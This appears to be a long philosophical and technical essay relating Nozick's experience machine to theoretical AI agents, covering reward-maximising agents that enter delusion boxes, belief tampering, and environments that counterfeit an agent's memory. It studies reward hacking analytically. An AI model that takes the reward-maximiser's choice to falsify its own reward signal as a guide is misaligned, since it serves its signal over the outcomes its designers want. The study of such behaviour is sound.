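Nozick thought we would refuse the machine, and he gave three reasons. We want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. We want to be a certain sort of person, but there is no answer to whether somebody who has floated in a tank for years is brave or kind. And the machine would confine us to a world no deeper than the one its makers could construct.

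### The argument against hedonism

Nozick's conclusion in 1974 was that something matters to us besides experience. Other philosophers used his example against hedonism about well-being, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how good a life is for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* distinguishes two versions of the argument. One goes directly from what most reasonable people value to what is valuable, which is invalid. Most people value wealth, but it doesn't follow that somebody who doesn't value it is making a mistake. The better version is an inference to the best explanation:

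1. If hedonism is true, a life in the machine is better for a person than an ordinary life, because it contains more pleasure.
2. Most people would rather not live in the machine.
3. The best explanation for this is that contact with reality is good for people in itself.
4. So something other than pleasure and pain is good for people, and hedonism is false.

The same argument applies to any theory on which only a person's mental states matter. Many philosophers considered it decisive, and one critic listed 28 scholars who had written that it succeeds.

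### Everitt and Hutter's comparison

In a footnote to their 2016 paper, Everitt and Hutter compare the debate over Nozick's experience machine to the difference between reward-maximising and state-valuing agents. They describe a machine that offers you the most pleasant delusions but makes you useless to the real world. They write that a reward-maximising agent would enter it and a state-valuing agent (their "utility agent") would not.

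The footnote gives no argument for its claim, but the paper's definitions mostly support it. No other option offers more reward than the machine, and an agent that has become useless will usually leave the world in a worse state.

The second verdict depends on the agent becoming useless once it enters the machine. Nozick tried to exclude a similar consideration by letting everyone else plug in too. If an agent cares only whether a bridge gets built, and a crew will build it just as well after the agent enters, the agent has no reason to refuse.

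Nozick considered a similar case, a "result machine" that would bring about in the world whatever results you would have produced yourself. He thought this would still leave something out, and suggested that we may want to live our own lives in contact with reality. A state-valuing agent could want something similar only if its utility depended on who built the bridge as well as on whether the bridge existed. A designer who just wants a bridge has no reason to include the builder in the agent's utility function.

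The two debates also have different subjects. Hedonism is a theory of what is good for a person, and people can choose against their own good, for example out of duty. The theory of universal agents includes only a utility function, which determines what the agent chooses, and has no separate account of what would be good for the agent. Nozick went further in 1989 and wrote that connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it. The theory of universal agents has no corresponding claim.

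### An agent that cannot forget

The two cases also differ in memory. An agent with perfect memory remembers every program it sends to the delusion box, whereas Nozick's customers forget that they have plugged in.

Such an agent therefore can't make the choice that Nozick's machine offers, which is to choose a delusion and then fall for it. Nozick's customer can do this only because the customer forgets the choice, whereas the agent would remember it. The agent can still fall for a delusion that it didn't choose and that someone else set up out of its sight.

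The delusion box alters only the agent's signals, whereas Nozick's machine also alters its beliefs. This makes no difference to a reward-maximising agent, which gets a reward of 1 whether or not it remembers why. It matters to a belief-maximising agent because, with perfect memory, that agent would refuse to enter a machine it would remember entering, and Nozick's machine removes that memory.

But erasing one memory might not be enough. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw pointed out that most people know they are nothing special, so they would find it odd to suddenly rival Proust. To make such experiences convincing, the machine would have to change much of a person's psychology, and the person who had them might no longer be the one who entered. Ben Bramble raised a similar worry about erasing even the memory of plugging in, and Nozick called plugging in "a kind of suicide". If the person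 doesn't survive, refusing the machine is no evidence against hedonism, because a hedonist also has a reason to avoid death.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the thought experiment implicitly stipulates that the customer survives. An agent that values the state of the world doesn't need this stipulation, because its utility function can score futures in which the agent no longer exists. It can therefore compare the options without settling whether the agent in the tank would still be the same one.

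### Which people resemble which agents?

An example Nozick gave in 1989 shows the human attitude closest to that of a state-valuing agent. A man is proud of his art and happy with his family, but the critics only pretend to admire his work, his partner is unfaithful and his children detest him. He never finds out. Nozick says that this man wants his art and family life to be as he believes they are, not merely to take pleasure in them. Most of us would not wish such a life on our children, which Nozick takes as a sign that "We care about what is actually the case".

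A belief-maximising agent resembles someone who accepts subjective desire-satisfactionism, the theory that a person's life goes better when they believe they are getting what they want, whether or not they are. On this theory, the deceived man's life is as good for him as it would be if everyone were sincere.

A reward-maximising agent resembles a hedonist, but only imperfectly, because many human pleasures depend on beliefs. People can't take much pride in a novel if they know that a machine only made them feel as though they had written it, which is why Nozick's customers have to forget that they are in the machine. Even a committed hedonist might turn down a tank if they would remember being in it, while a reward-maximising agent would still enter.

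A pill that improves people's mood without changing what they see would be closer to this agent's choice than Nozick's machine is, since the agent needs to falsify only its reward. Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared an "experience pill" of this kind with Nozick's machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of their participants chose pleasure when a machine provided it, and 53% when a pill did.

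In 2021 Inglis described to participants at a Chinese university a machine that gives a constant, heroin-like high and no simulated world. She asked whether a future in which every sentient being was connected to one would be good and worth aiming for, and only 5.3% said yes. This is much lower than the figure for the pill, but the questions differ. People may be willing to take a pill themselves and still object to a future in which nobody does anything else.

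### What people choose when they are already inside

Nozick's argument works only if people refuse the machine because they value reality. In 1994 Adam Kolber suggested checking this by asking people whether they would leave a machine they were already in. Felipe De Brigard tried this in 2010. In his scenario, as The Chronicle of Higher Education described it, a man comes to your door and tells you that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

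De Brigard gave each version to 24 students. In one version, the student's real life was in a maximum-security prison, and 87% preferred to stay in the machine. In another, the student was really a multimillionaire artist living in Monaco, and 50% preferred to stay. A third version did not describe the real life.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only 13% chose reality when they imagined already being in the machine, but it does not mention that reality in this version was a prison. Leaving that out can easily mislead readers, because someone who valued reality a great deal might still not go to prison for it. The Monaco result is better evidence because half of the students stayed in the machine even though their real lives would have been pleasant, though that half was only 12 people.

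De Brigard's explanation was status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for keeping things as they are. To see how this threatens Nozick's argument, suppose a person values a life in reality at $R$ and a life in the machine at $M$, but adds a bonus $b$ to whichever life they already have. They will refuse to plug in if

$$R + b > M$$

and refuse to unplug if

$$M + b > R.$$

Both are true whenever the difference between $R$ and $M$ is smaller than $b$. So a person could value the machine more, as hedonism recommends, and still refuse to enter it. The third premise of the argument would then be false, because the value of reality would not be the best explanation for the refusal.

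This problem does not arise for an agent that maximises expected utility. Everitt and Hutter's formulas compare the results of the available actions and give no extra value to staying in the present situation. If the state-valuing bridge builder found itself inside the machine and could leave without losing anything, it would make the same comparison and leave. A reward-maximising agent would enter the machine if it was outside and stay if it was already inside.

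A designer could write a utility function that favoured leaving things alone, but that preference would be one of the agent's values, not a bias. A bias would also matter less in the agent's case, because the designer already knows the agent's utility function and is trying to predict its choice, whereas Nozick has to infer what people value from what they choose.

### Removing the bias

De Brigard's scenarios are still open to status quo bias, because they make the machine the status quo. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tried to design a scenario that favoured neither side. He surveyed first-year philosophy and marketing students, each of whom read one scenario.

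In Nozick's original scenario, 66 of 79 students (84%) chose reality. But about a third of those 66 gave reasons that ignored the stipulations, such as worrying that the machine would break down. Others wrote that they had responsibilities to other people, although Nozick had said nobody needed to stay outside to help.

In Weijers's new scenario, a stranger named Boris learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose the machine or reality for the rest of his life, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to say which choice would be best for Boris himself, and 54.5% said the machine. With about 80 respondents, this is too close to an even split to show that most people favour the machine.

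In *Experience Machine Experiments*, a 2018 talk, Weijers uses two intermediate scenarios to break down the roughly 40-percentage-point difference between Nozick's scenario and the one about Boris. Removing distractions from Nozick's version accounted for 16 points, choosing for a stranger instead of oneself for 12, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality for another 12. Only the last step isolates the effect of the status quo, though choosing for a stranger probably weakens it too. Status quo bias seems real, but it explains only part of why people refuse Nozick's machine.

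Some of what looks like bias may also be reasonable. Basil Smith suggested that people want to keep their existing relationships, which they would lose by unplugging in De Brigard's scenarios. Weijers tested this with Americans he recruited online. He offered 140 of them a place in a machine that would give them experiences of enhanced versions of the people they knew, and 42% said they should accept. He told another 101 that their family and friends had all accepted places in machines of their own, so participants would lose contact with them whether or not they accepted. Of these, 68% said they should accept. For many people, then, much of the appeal of staying in reality seems to be the people there.

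A state-valuing agent could have the same reason to stay if its utility depended on its relationships. Hibbard mentions health and human relations as things he cares about now. An expected-utility maximiser that valued them would count their loss against moving, as it would any other loss.

### How much can the hedonist explain?

Hedonists can accept that many people refuse the machine and still deny that reality is valuable in itself. Matthew Silverstein argued that people come to want contact with reality because the desire for pleasure shapes all their other desires. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his argument relies on unconscious desires for which there is little evidence. It accepts a weaker version, in which people avoid the machine partly because the thought of plugging in is unpleasant.

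Universal agents show that Silverstein's kind of explanation is at least possible. Hutter's robot refused to hack its reward because doing so would shorten its life and reduce its total reward. It cared only about reward, but somebody who saw only the refusal might conclude that it cared about the true state of the world. People, too, usually get more pleasure in the long run if they know what is going on around them, and they may have learned to want the truth for that reason. But Nozick's machine guarantees the pleasure, which is a difficulty for the hedonist, because anyone who fully accepts the stipulations and still refuses must be acting on a habit or on some other value.

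Philosophers do not seem much better than laypeople at accepting the stipulations. Guido Löhr found in 2018 that 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread or resisted the scenario, compared with 39% of laypeople. The philosophers were also only slightly more consistent across versions of the scenario.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, tried to isolate the value of reality by asking participants to choose between two equally happy lives for a hypothetical man, Boris. Of 81 participants, 73 chose the real life. One criticism is that participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Rowland replies that only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting that they would have chosen that answer.

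A more serious criticism is that the real life in this version gives Boris just as much pleasure as the alternative. Even somebody who is 99% sure of hedonism should choose the real life, because there is a small chance that it also gives him something else worth having. Rowland's result therefore shows that few people are certain that reality has no value, but not that they value it much.

In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still favours psychological explanations of refusal, and now cites risk aversion as well as status quo bias. He also points to virtual environments such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences.

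But a person who accepts the machine need not be a hedonist either. Rowland suggests that many people value both reality and pleasure, and will give up reality for enough pleasure. This would explain why more of De Brigard's students chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Stevenson (2018) similarly argues in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being* that these judgements are about trade-offs and do not directly reveal what is valuable.

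Suppose the bridge builder has mixed values of this kind, with a weight of $p$ on the "good" signal and $1-p$ on the bridge. The calculation is the same as for the agent that was unsure which of the two mattered, so it enters the machine only if $p$ is above about 0.66. If it refuses, an onlooker who knows the odds can conclude that $p is below this figure, but not that the agent cares only about the bridge. If it enters, it may still give the bridge a weight of up to about a third.

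## Could a universal agent tell that its memory had been altered?

With perfect memory, the bridge builder would not believe what the deluding machine showed it, because its history would contain the action "enter". If the machine deleted that record, as Nozick's machine does for its customers, the agent would lose this protection unless it could tell that its history had been changed. Orseau and Ring ask whether even an agent with unlimited computing power could detect such a change.

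### A memory that the environment writes

In the standard theory, the environment returns one observation at each step and the agent adds it to its history. In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment returns the whole history. If $m_t$ is the agent's memory at step $t$ and $o_t$ is what the environment returns, then

$$m_{t+1} = o_t.$$

The memory starts out empty. An environment that leaves the memory intact returns the old record plus one new entry, the latest action and observation. An environment that alters it can return any record, of any length. The agent has no other copy, so it uses the returned record, $m_t$, in its usual formula in place of the true history. The environment cannot change the agent's code.

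Orseau and Ring use four terms for such records:

- A record is true if it has gained exactly one entry at every step and no earlier entry has ever changed.
- A record is counterfeit if it is not true.
- A record is policy-consistent if each action in it is the one the agent would have chosen after the entries before it.
- A record is watch-consistent if it has as many entries as there have been steps.

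The agent cannot directly check whether its record is true, because it has only the latest version. It can check policy-consistency by running its own decision rule over the record. To check watch-consistency, it needs a clock that the environment cannot alter.

The agents in this part of the paper would not run these checks, because they never suspect that their memories have been altered and their usual formula does not include such checks. The question is therefore whether the record contains evidence of alteration that an agent could find if it looked.

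### Actions the agent would not have taken

Some records are provably counterfeit (Theorem 1). The agents here choose their actions by a fixed rule, so if a record contains an action that the rule would not have produced, something has altered the record.

Suppose a two-step agent pulls the lever first and switches to the button only if it sees a 0. A record that begins with "button, 0.4" is counterfeit, because this agent would have started with the lever.

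The same check can sometimes expose a false observation. Suppose the true record is "lever, 0; button, 0.4" and the environment changes the 0 to a 1. The agent would have pulled the lever again after seeing a 1, so the second entry no longer fits its policy. But the environment can also change the second entry to "lever, 1", which makes the record consistent with the policy even though both entries are false.

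For any sequence of observations, the agent would have taken exactly one sequence of actions. With two possible actions and two possible observations, there are $4^{10}$ records of ten entries, about a million, of which $2^{10}$, or 1,024, are consistent with the agent's policy. An environment that made up a record at random would therefore pass the check about once in a thousand attempts, while one that could compute the agent's choices would pass every time.

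Theorem 1 also needs the assumption that each new entry in a true record names the action the agent actually took. Orseau and Ring's definition of a true record requires entries to accumulate one at a time and never change, but it omits this assumption. Under their definition, a record could therefore contain an action the agent would never have taken and still count as true.

### Cutting back the record

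Theorem 2 shows that a record of complicated behaviour can be counterfeited no matter how long it is. An environment can keep altering the record, as often as once every few steps, without ever making it inconsistent with the agent's policy.

The environment leaves the agent's memory unaltered for $N$ steps, where $N > 2$. It then deletes the second half of the new entries, changes the last remaining observation, and repeats the cycle.

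For example, with $N = 4$, consider a simple agent that pulls the lever (L) at the start and whenever its last observation was 1, and presses the button (B) whenever its last observation was 0. "L1" means it pulled the lever and saw a 1.

| Step | Agent's action | Record the environment returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | L1 |
| 2 | L | L1 L0 |
| 3 | B | L1 L0 B0 |
| 4 | B | L1 L0 B0 B1 |
| 5 | L | L1 L1 |
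| 6 | L | L1 L1 L0 |
| 7 | B | L1 L1 L0 B1 |
| 8 | L | L1 L1 L0 B1 L1 |
| 9 | L | L1 L1 L0 B1 L1 L0 |
| 10 | B | L1 L1 L0 B0 |

At step 5 the environment keeps only the first two entries and changes the second observation from 0 to 1. At step 10 it keeps the first four and changes the fourth observation from 1 to 0. Every record in the table is policy-consistent. After 1,000 steps, the agent would have a record of 400 entries, and the environment would have altered it 200 times.

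The trick works because each action depends only on the entries before it. When the environment changes the last observation in the record, no later action remains that could conflict with the change. The environment doesn't need to predict anything, because the agent supplies each new action. The trick should therefore work on any agent that lacks a clock, even an unpredictable one.

Orseau and Ring add that the environment may gain more information about the agent than the agent can detect. By step 6, for example, the environment has received the agent's actions after "L1 L0" and after "L1 L1", but the agent remembers only the second case.

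### Agents with a trustworthy clock

An agent with a clock could detect that its memory had been truncated. If its record had only four entries at step 10, the agent would know that six were missing.

With a clock in place, the environment must supply an entry for every step. If it changes an old observation, it must also fill in what the agent would have done afterwards, which it has to predict because the agent never faced that situation. Orseau and Ring consider how well the environment could do this for three kinds of agent, again offering "statements" instead of theorems.

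Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, describe a standard way to defeat a computable agent, which is to build an environment that predicts the agent's actions and punishes it for them. This generally fails against a universal agent, because the agent is incomputable and the environment would have to be incomputable too. But a universal agent can settle into a computable routine, which an environment that is an ordinary program can then predict.

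Statement 1 is that an environment can alter a prediction-seeking agent's record infinitely often while keeping it consistent with the agent's policy and clock. This agent makes a limited number of mistakes before it predicts its observations perfectly. Orseau and Ring argue that its behaviour then becomes computable; for example, it might repeat one action forever.

Their construction uses two honest environments, one in which the agent always observes 0 and one in which it always observes 1. Suppose the agent has settled into a computable routine in both by step 100. A third environment imitates the first for 100 steps. At step 101 it returns the record the agent would have had in the second environment, with 101 ones. At step 102 it returns a record with 102 zeros, and it keeps switching forever. The agent's whole record changes at each of these steps, yet every version has the right length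 and contains the right actions. In each version the agent's latest prediction also came true, so the agent is doing perfectly by its own measure.

The third environment is computable because it needs only a finite table of the agent's actions before step 100 and a program for the routine after that. Nobody could generally find the table by computation, since the agent's early behaviour may be incomputable. The argument rules out any guarantee against such an environment, but it does not provide a practical way to attack the agent.

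Statement 2 is the same claim about reward-maximising agents. In 2010 Orseau showed that AIXI eventually stops exploring in some environments. Lattimore and Hutter call this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploring and using what it knows in a principled way.

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives an example. A Bayesian agent assigns probability 1/2 to one world and divides the other half among an infinite sequence of worlds, in decreasing amounts. Early in its life the agent has to explore. But if it explores at step 100 and gets a reward of 0, further exploration is so unlikely to lead to more reward that the agent should not give up any reward for it. Once such an agent stops exploring, it settles on computable behaviour, and the construction for the prediction-seeking agent works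 again.

An unlucky prior can make AIXI predictable even sooner. Leike and Hutter constructed a dogmatic prior that can keep AIXI on a chosen computable policy from its first step. An environment could then run that policy to compute the right actions for a false record.

A designer could add exploration to a reward-maximising agent so that it eventually learned about every environment. Orseau and Ring reply that the agent would still have to spend an ever larger share of its time collecting reward, and that in some environments its behaviour would be computable most of the time. The argument still holds if the environment can detect those periods, because the environment could limit its changes to the times between bursts of exploration.

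### Why the knowledge-seeking agent is harder to fool

According to Statement 3, any environment that alters a knowledge-seeking agent's record infinitely often makes that record inconsistent with the policy or the clock.

Orseau and Ring argue by contradiction that no program can keep predicting the knowledge-seeking agent's actions. If a program could always predict the agent's next action, another program could describe a world identical to the real one except that any unpredicted action led to a different observation. The agent would never take such an action, so it would never discover which world it was in. A reward-maximising agent might accept this, but for the knowledge-seeking agent it contradicts Orseau's earlier proof that its exploration converges to the optimum. An environment that kept altering the agent's memory would therefore eventually record an action that the agent would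 not have taken.

The argument moves quickly from convergence to telling every pair of worlds apart, but a later result supports this step. Orseau and colleagues proved that their 2013 version of the agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, which would mean it could not stay ignorant forever about what the unpredicted action would do.

Orseau and Ring caution that predicting the agent may not be the only way to produce a false record that passes the check. The environment might take the agent's existing record and apply a mechanical transformation that yields another record consistent with the agent's policy. Swapping every 0 and 1 would not work, because the agent's first action is always the same and the swap would change it. But they have not shown that every other transformation fails. For example, if two observations never affected the agent's later actions,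 the environment could exchange them freely.

The convergence proof is also limited to an agent whose memory nothing can alter, and Orseau and Ring rely on that case to show that the agent is unpredictable. Their argument covers only deterministic environments. "Finitely often" could still mean a million times, or once when the agent had an important decision to make.

### Would encryption help?

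A reward-maximising agent might try to protect its memory by encrypting it. Orseau and Ring answer that this could work, at best, in environments that let the agent write to its own memory, which their model does not guarantee. The agent outputs an action, and the environment determines what the next record contains. If every observation is 0, for example, the record contains the agent's actions and a row of zeros, and the agent cannot store an encrypted version instead.

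Orseau also told Muehlhauser that security by obfuscation can only delay someone who wants to hack a memory, even a natural one in a brain.

Hibbard thinks a more realistic agent would have a small secure memory that the environment can neither read nor change. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, he proposes that the agent use it to hold keys for message authentication codes. A message authentication code is a short tag computed from a record and a secret key. Someone who changes the record without knowing the key cannot compute the new tag, so the agent will notice that the record and tag do not match. The agent would then have a reason to protect the secure memory above everything else.

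This is a sensible way to build a computer, but it avoids Orseau and Ring's problem by assuming that part of the agent's memory is safe. It also detects changes without reversing them. The agent would need a secure step counter too, because otherwise the environment could return an earlier record with its old tag, which would still match.

The agent's actions already serve as a weak authentication code, with its policy as the secret key. Each action depends on the entries before it, so only something that can compute the policy can fill in the right actions for a false record. A prediction-seeking or reward-maximising agent eventually reveals its key by settling into a routine, but the knowledge-seeking agent never does if Statement 3 is right.

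### What this implies for a state-valuing agent

Orseau and Ring do not discuss agents that value the true state of the world. Their arguments suggest that such values would not by themselves help an agent detect a counterfeit memory, though this is an inference and not one of their results. The check in Theorem 1 compares the record with the agent's policy, so the agent's values matter only because they affect which actions the policy selects.

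Suppose the bridge builder must wait a day after receiving its signal before deciding whether to replace the bridge. It works, sees "bad" and waits. Overnight, the environment changes "bad" to "good" in its record. The new record has the right length, and it is also policy-consistent, because the agent would have worked and waited whichever signal it received. The agent is now 97% confident that the bridge is sound and keeps it. The true chance is 31%, and the smaller replacement would have been worth 0.5.

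If the environment does this every time the signal is "bad", the value of the agent's plan falls from 0.85 to 0.8. A display that always reads "good" causes the same loss, but an agent that remembered turning it on would not be misled, whereas this one has a false belief and no evidence against it. Orseau and Ring remark that altering an agent's memory may be a particularly effective way to change its behaviour. In this case, the agent does the wrong thing even though its goal hasn't changed.

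The agent's values affect which false records would fail the check. A record of entering the machine would prove to the state-valuing agent that something had altered its memory, because it would never have entered. The reward-maximising agent would instead find a record of refusing suspicious. But an environment that can compute the agent's choices can write a record that would pass either agent's check.

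A state-valuing agent is likely to become predictable over a long life, for much the same reason as AIXI. It explores when the information might help it improve the world. Once the bridge is standing and the agent has a good maintenance routine, it may have no reason to try anything new, and an environment could then alter its record indefinitely. The agent would be as hard to fool as the knowledge-seeking agent only if its goal required equally unpredictable exploration.

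A designer could make the agent unpredictable by having it choose some actions at random, but this would weaken the check. If the agent might have taken any action at any step, no recorded action can prove that the record is false, and the agent could conclude at most that the record is improbable. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent that acts randomly could verify its own history.

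## What would it choose if the machine could alter its memory?

In Orseau and Ring's model, the environment alters the agent's memory without warning. Suppose instead that, before the bridge builder chooses, the owner of the deluding machine tells it exactly what will happen. If the builder enters, the machine will show it "good", as before, and then replace the record of entering with a record of having worked and seen "good".

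The probability of a sound bridge is still 0.8 if the agent works and 0.3 if it enters the machine, and the honest signal is still correct 90% of the time. An agent that enters will come out with a false memory that it cannot tell from a true one. If it trusts that memory, it will be about 97% confident that the bridge is sound, when the actual chance is 30%.

### Three answers to the offer

The state-valuing agent refuses to enter the machine. Changing its memory doesn't affect the bridge, so it still compares 0.8 with 0.3. It can foresee how confident it would be after entering, but its utility depends on the bridge, not that confidence.

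The belief-maximising agent enters the machine because its later confidence in the bridge will then be 0.97, compared with an average of 0.8 if it works instead.

A belief-maximising agent that assumed its memory was perfect would also refuse, but only because it failed to understand that the machine could give it exactly what it wanted. Whatever the owner told it, its formula would add "enter, good" to its history, so it would expect to remember entering and to be only 30% confident.

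| Agent | Value of working | Value of entering | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-valuing | 0.8 | 0.3 | Works |
| Belief-maximising | 0.8 | 0.97 | Enters |
| Belief-maximising, assumes perfect memory | 0.8 | 0.3 | Works |

The reward-maximising agent enters too, as it did when the machine left its memory alone.

### Where the derivation breaks

The state-valuing and belief-maximising agents agreed under perfect memory because an agent's expected later estimate of utility equalled its present one. The first step of that derivation multiplied two probabilities to get a third:

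$$P(o \mid ha)\,P(s \mid hao) = P(s,o \mid ha).$$

Both factors on the left assume that the agent took action $a$. With the new machine they no longer do. The agent predicts the signal knowing that it has entered, but it later judges the bridge from a memory $m$ in which it worked. The product becomes

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{enter})\;P(\text{sound} \mid \text{work, good}) = 1 \times 0.97,$$

while the probability of a sound bridge and a "good" signal after entering is only 0.3. The chess-playing value learner had a similar fault, because it predicted rewards with one set of probabilities and learned from them with another.

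### Knowing one's own policy

An agent that knew about the machine might not trust a record of having worked. It could estimate how often an agent like itself gets such a record by entering the machine rather than by working.

Suppose the agent enters with probability $e$ and knows this about itself. It can get the memory "worked, good" by working and seeing "good", or by entering. Its confidence in the bridge, given that memory, should be

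$$\frac{0.72(1-e) + 0.3e}{0.74(1-e) + e}.$$

For an agent that never enters, this is 0.97. For one that enters half the time, it is $0.51/0.87$, or about 0.59.

When beliefs are formed this way, the agent's average confidence that the bridge is sound again equals the true chance under its policy. The agent that enters half the time has the memory "worked, good" with probability 0.87 and is then 59% confident. It has the memory "worked, bad" with probability 0.13 and is then 31% confident. Its average confidence is 0.55, which is also the true chance. Since no policy can raise average confidence above the true chance, a belief-maximising agent does best by never entering.

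But the equality does not hold for a single choice. If the agent departs from its policy once, its later beliefs will still reflect the policy and not the departure. The table shows the agent's average later confidence under each of three policies.

| Probability of entering under the policy | Enters this time | Works this time | Whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
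| 1 | 0.300 | 0.302 | 0.30 |

An agent that never enters would gain the most by entering once, because its record of having worked is the most credible. An agent that enters half the time would still gain by entering. The gain disappears only when $e$ reaches about 0.98, where the agent is about 31% confident whatever it does. So a belief-maximising agent that makes each choice separately, and knows its own habits, ends up entering almost every time. It is then much less confident than if it could have committed to staying out.

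Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, describe a related difficulty. In one of their examples, a person makes two choices and has forgotten the first by the time they make the second. The best plan is to choose "right" both times. But someone who plans to choose "left" both times cannot gain by changing only one choice, so they will never find the better plan by checking one choice at a time.

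The state-valuing agent avoids this trap when it decides whether to enter. Working is worth 0.8 and entering is worth 0.3 under every policy in the table, because the state of the bridge does not depend on what the agent will later believe.

### Why most agents have no reason to tamper with their beliefs

Everitt and colleagues call the same temptation belief tampering. Several agent designs in their paper compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the state of the world, so the agent might change its beliefs instead of the world. They compare this to Nozick's experience machine.

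They claim that none of their agents would have a reason to tamper with their own beliefs, because each agent chooses its actions using its current beliefs about future states, not the beliefs it will hold later. In their example, an agent can either move diamonds to a goal area or tamper with its beliefs about how many are there. If its model of the world is accurate, it predicts that moving the diamonds will put more of them in the goal area, so it moves them.

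A footnote explains how to build the belief-maximising agent, which would tamper with its memory. The designer would replace the agent's predictions of future states with predictions of its future "mental states", and assign rewards according to what the agent would believe in those states. If its memory were perfect, the bridge builder would make the same choices with or without this change.

Everitt and colleagues also try to support the claim with a causal diagram. The diagram already represents the agent's beliefs about its situation, so adding those beliefs as a part would put the diagram inside itself. They instead use the agent's memory as a stand-in for its beliefs, which they say covers many types of belief tampering but not all. In the diagram, the agent can alter the memory it will have at the next step, perhaps to forget an inconvenient fact. But that memory can affect later rewards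 only through the agent's next action, so the agent would gain only by making the memory more informative, as with observations.

The argument is convincing if the agent will interpret its memory correctly. If it won't, even a state-valuing agent might want to write something false. Suppose the bridge builder sees "bad" and knows that somebody will reverse its memory entry overnight and that it will trust whatever it reads in the morning. It should write "good", because the entry will be "bad" by morning and will lead it to a true belief and the right decision about replacing the bridge.

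Everitt and colleagues note that some learning systems seem to contradict their claim. If a system has a model of the world and a separate component that searches for plans, the search may find a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong about it. They reply that the claim concerns the model and the search together as one agent. The search component alone may well have an incentive to exploit the model, but they expect this to be less dangerous than other kinds of tampering, because a system that plans with a bad model usually achieves little.

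### The cost of expecting to remember

The agent that assumed perfect memory made the right choice about the bridge by luck. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, warn that an agent may tend towards very risky behaviour if it doesn't recognise that something might alter its memory. A state-valuing agent can behave this way too.

Suppose the bridge builder has worked and seen "bad", so the chance that its bridge is sound is 0.31. In the morning it can replace the bridge with a smaller one worth 0.5. If it spends the night in a machine that will change "bad" to "good" in its memory, the owner will give it tools that would make the replacement worth 0.6.

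If the agent assumes that it will remember the "bad" signal, it expects to use the tools and accepts the offer for a gain of 0.1. In the morning it reads "good", keeps the bridge and never uses the tools, so it gets 0.31 instead of 0.5.

A modification-aware agent, which allows for altered memory when it forms beliefs and plans, would foresee this and refuse. It could not rescue the deal by resolving to replace the bridge whatever its record showed. It would then also replace the bridge after a genuine "good", and its plan would be worth

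$$0.74 \times 0.5 + 0.26 \times 0.6 \approx 0.53,$$

compared with 0.85 for refusing the tools and trusting its record.

Refusing also makes the agent's memory more reliable. Since it never enters such machines by choice, it can mostly trust a record of "good" unless somebody might have forced it into one. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody forced it into the original memory-altering machine, its confidence after "worked, good" should be about 0.89 instead of 0.97.

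### Planning with a memory that may be false

Orseau and Ring propose a general value function for agents whose memories the environment can change. The environment, $\nu$, responds to the true history $h$, but the agent sees only its current memory $m$. The agent's policy $\pi$ therefore gives a probability to each action based on $m$ alone. The next observation, $o$, is also the agent's next memory:

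$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid m) \sum_o \nu(o \mid ha)\,\big[\gamma\,u(o) + V^{\pi}_{\nu}(hao)\big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight the agent gives to that step. The best policy is the one with the highest value at the start of the agent's life, averaged over all the environments it considers possible.

This formula evaluates whole policies, so it accounts for every memory that a policy might produce. It does not specify what an agent should believe partway through its life or whether it should reconsider its policy. Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example shows that this can be a problem even for somebody who cares only about where he ends up.

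### The absent-minded driver

A man in a bar is planning his drive home. To get there, he has to leave the highway at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he will spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other.

If he plans always to exit, he gets 0. If he plans always to continue, he gets 1. But he can do better by tossing a coin at each exit. If he continues with probability $p$, his expected payoff is

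$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is highest at $p = 2/3$, where he exits a third of the time and expects 4/3.

Suppose he follows this plan and reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he thinks he is at the first with probability 0.6. If he chooses a new probability of exiting based on that belief, and expects to use it at any later exit too, he should exit two thirds of the time. He would therefore like to change his plan, even though he has learned nothing unexpected and wants the same things as before. The only plan he would not want to change is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth only about 1.19.

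Piccione and Rubinstein also consider a driver who reconsiders only his present choice and takes his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. Under the original plan, exiting and continuing are then both worth 1.6 to him, so he has no reason to depart from it. They prove that the best plan always passes this test. They do not think either way of reasoning is right in every case, but they do think the driver should stick to the plan that was best when he was in the bar.

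A plan can pass the test without being the best one. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) relates such decisions to finding the highest point of a polynomial, which for the driver is $4p - 3p^2$. Checking single choices can find points where a small change brings no immediate improvement. The driver's polynomial has only one such point, but a longer problem may have several, and some may be far below the highest.

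An agent can also greatly overestimate the benefit of departing from its policy just once. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) considers a driver who always exits and works out what he would expect from continuing just once. Since he never gets past the first exit, he must be there now, so he expects to continue and then exit at the second. With the payoffs above he would get 4, which is three times the average payoff of the best policy. The belief-maximising bridge builder makes the same kind of calculation when it expects 0.97 from entering just once.

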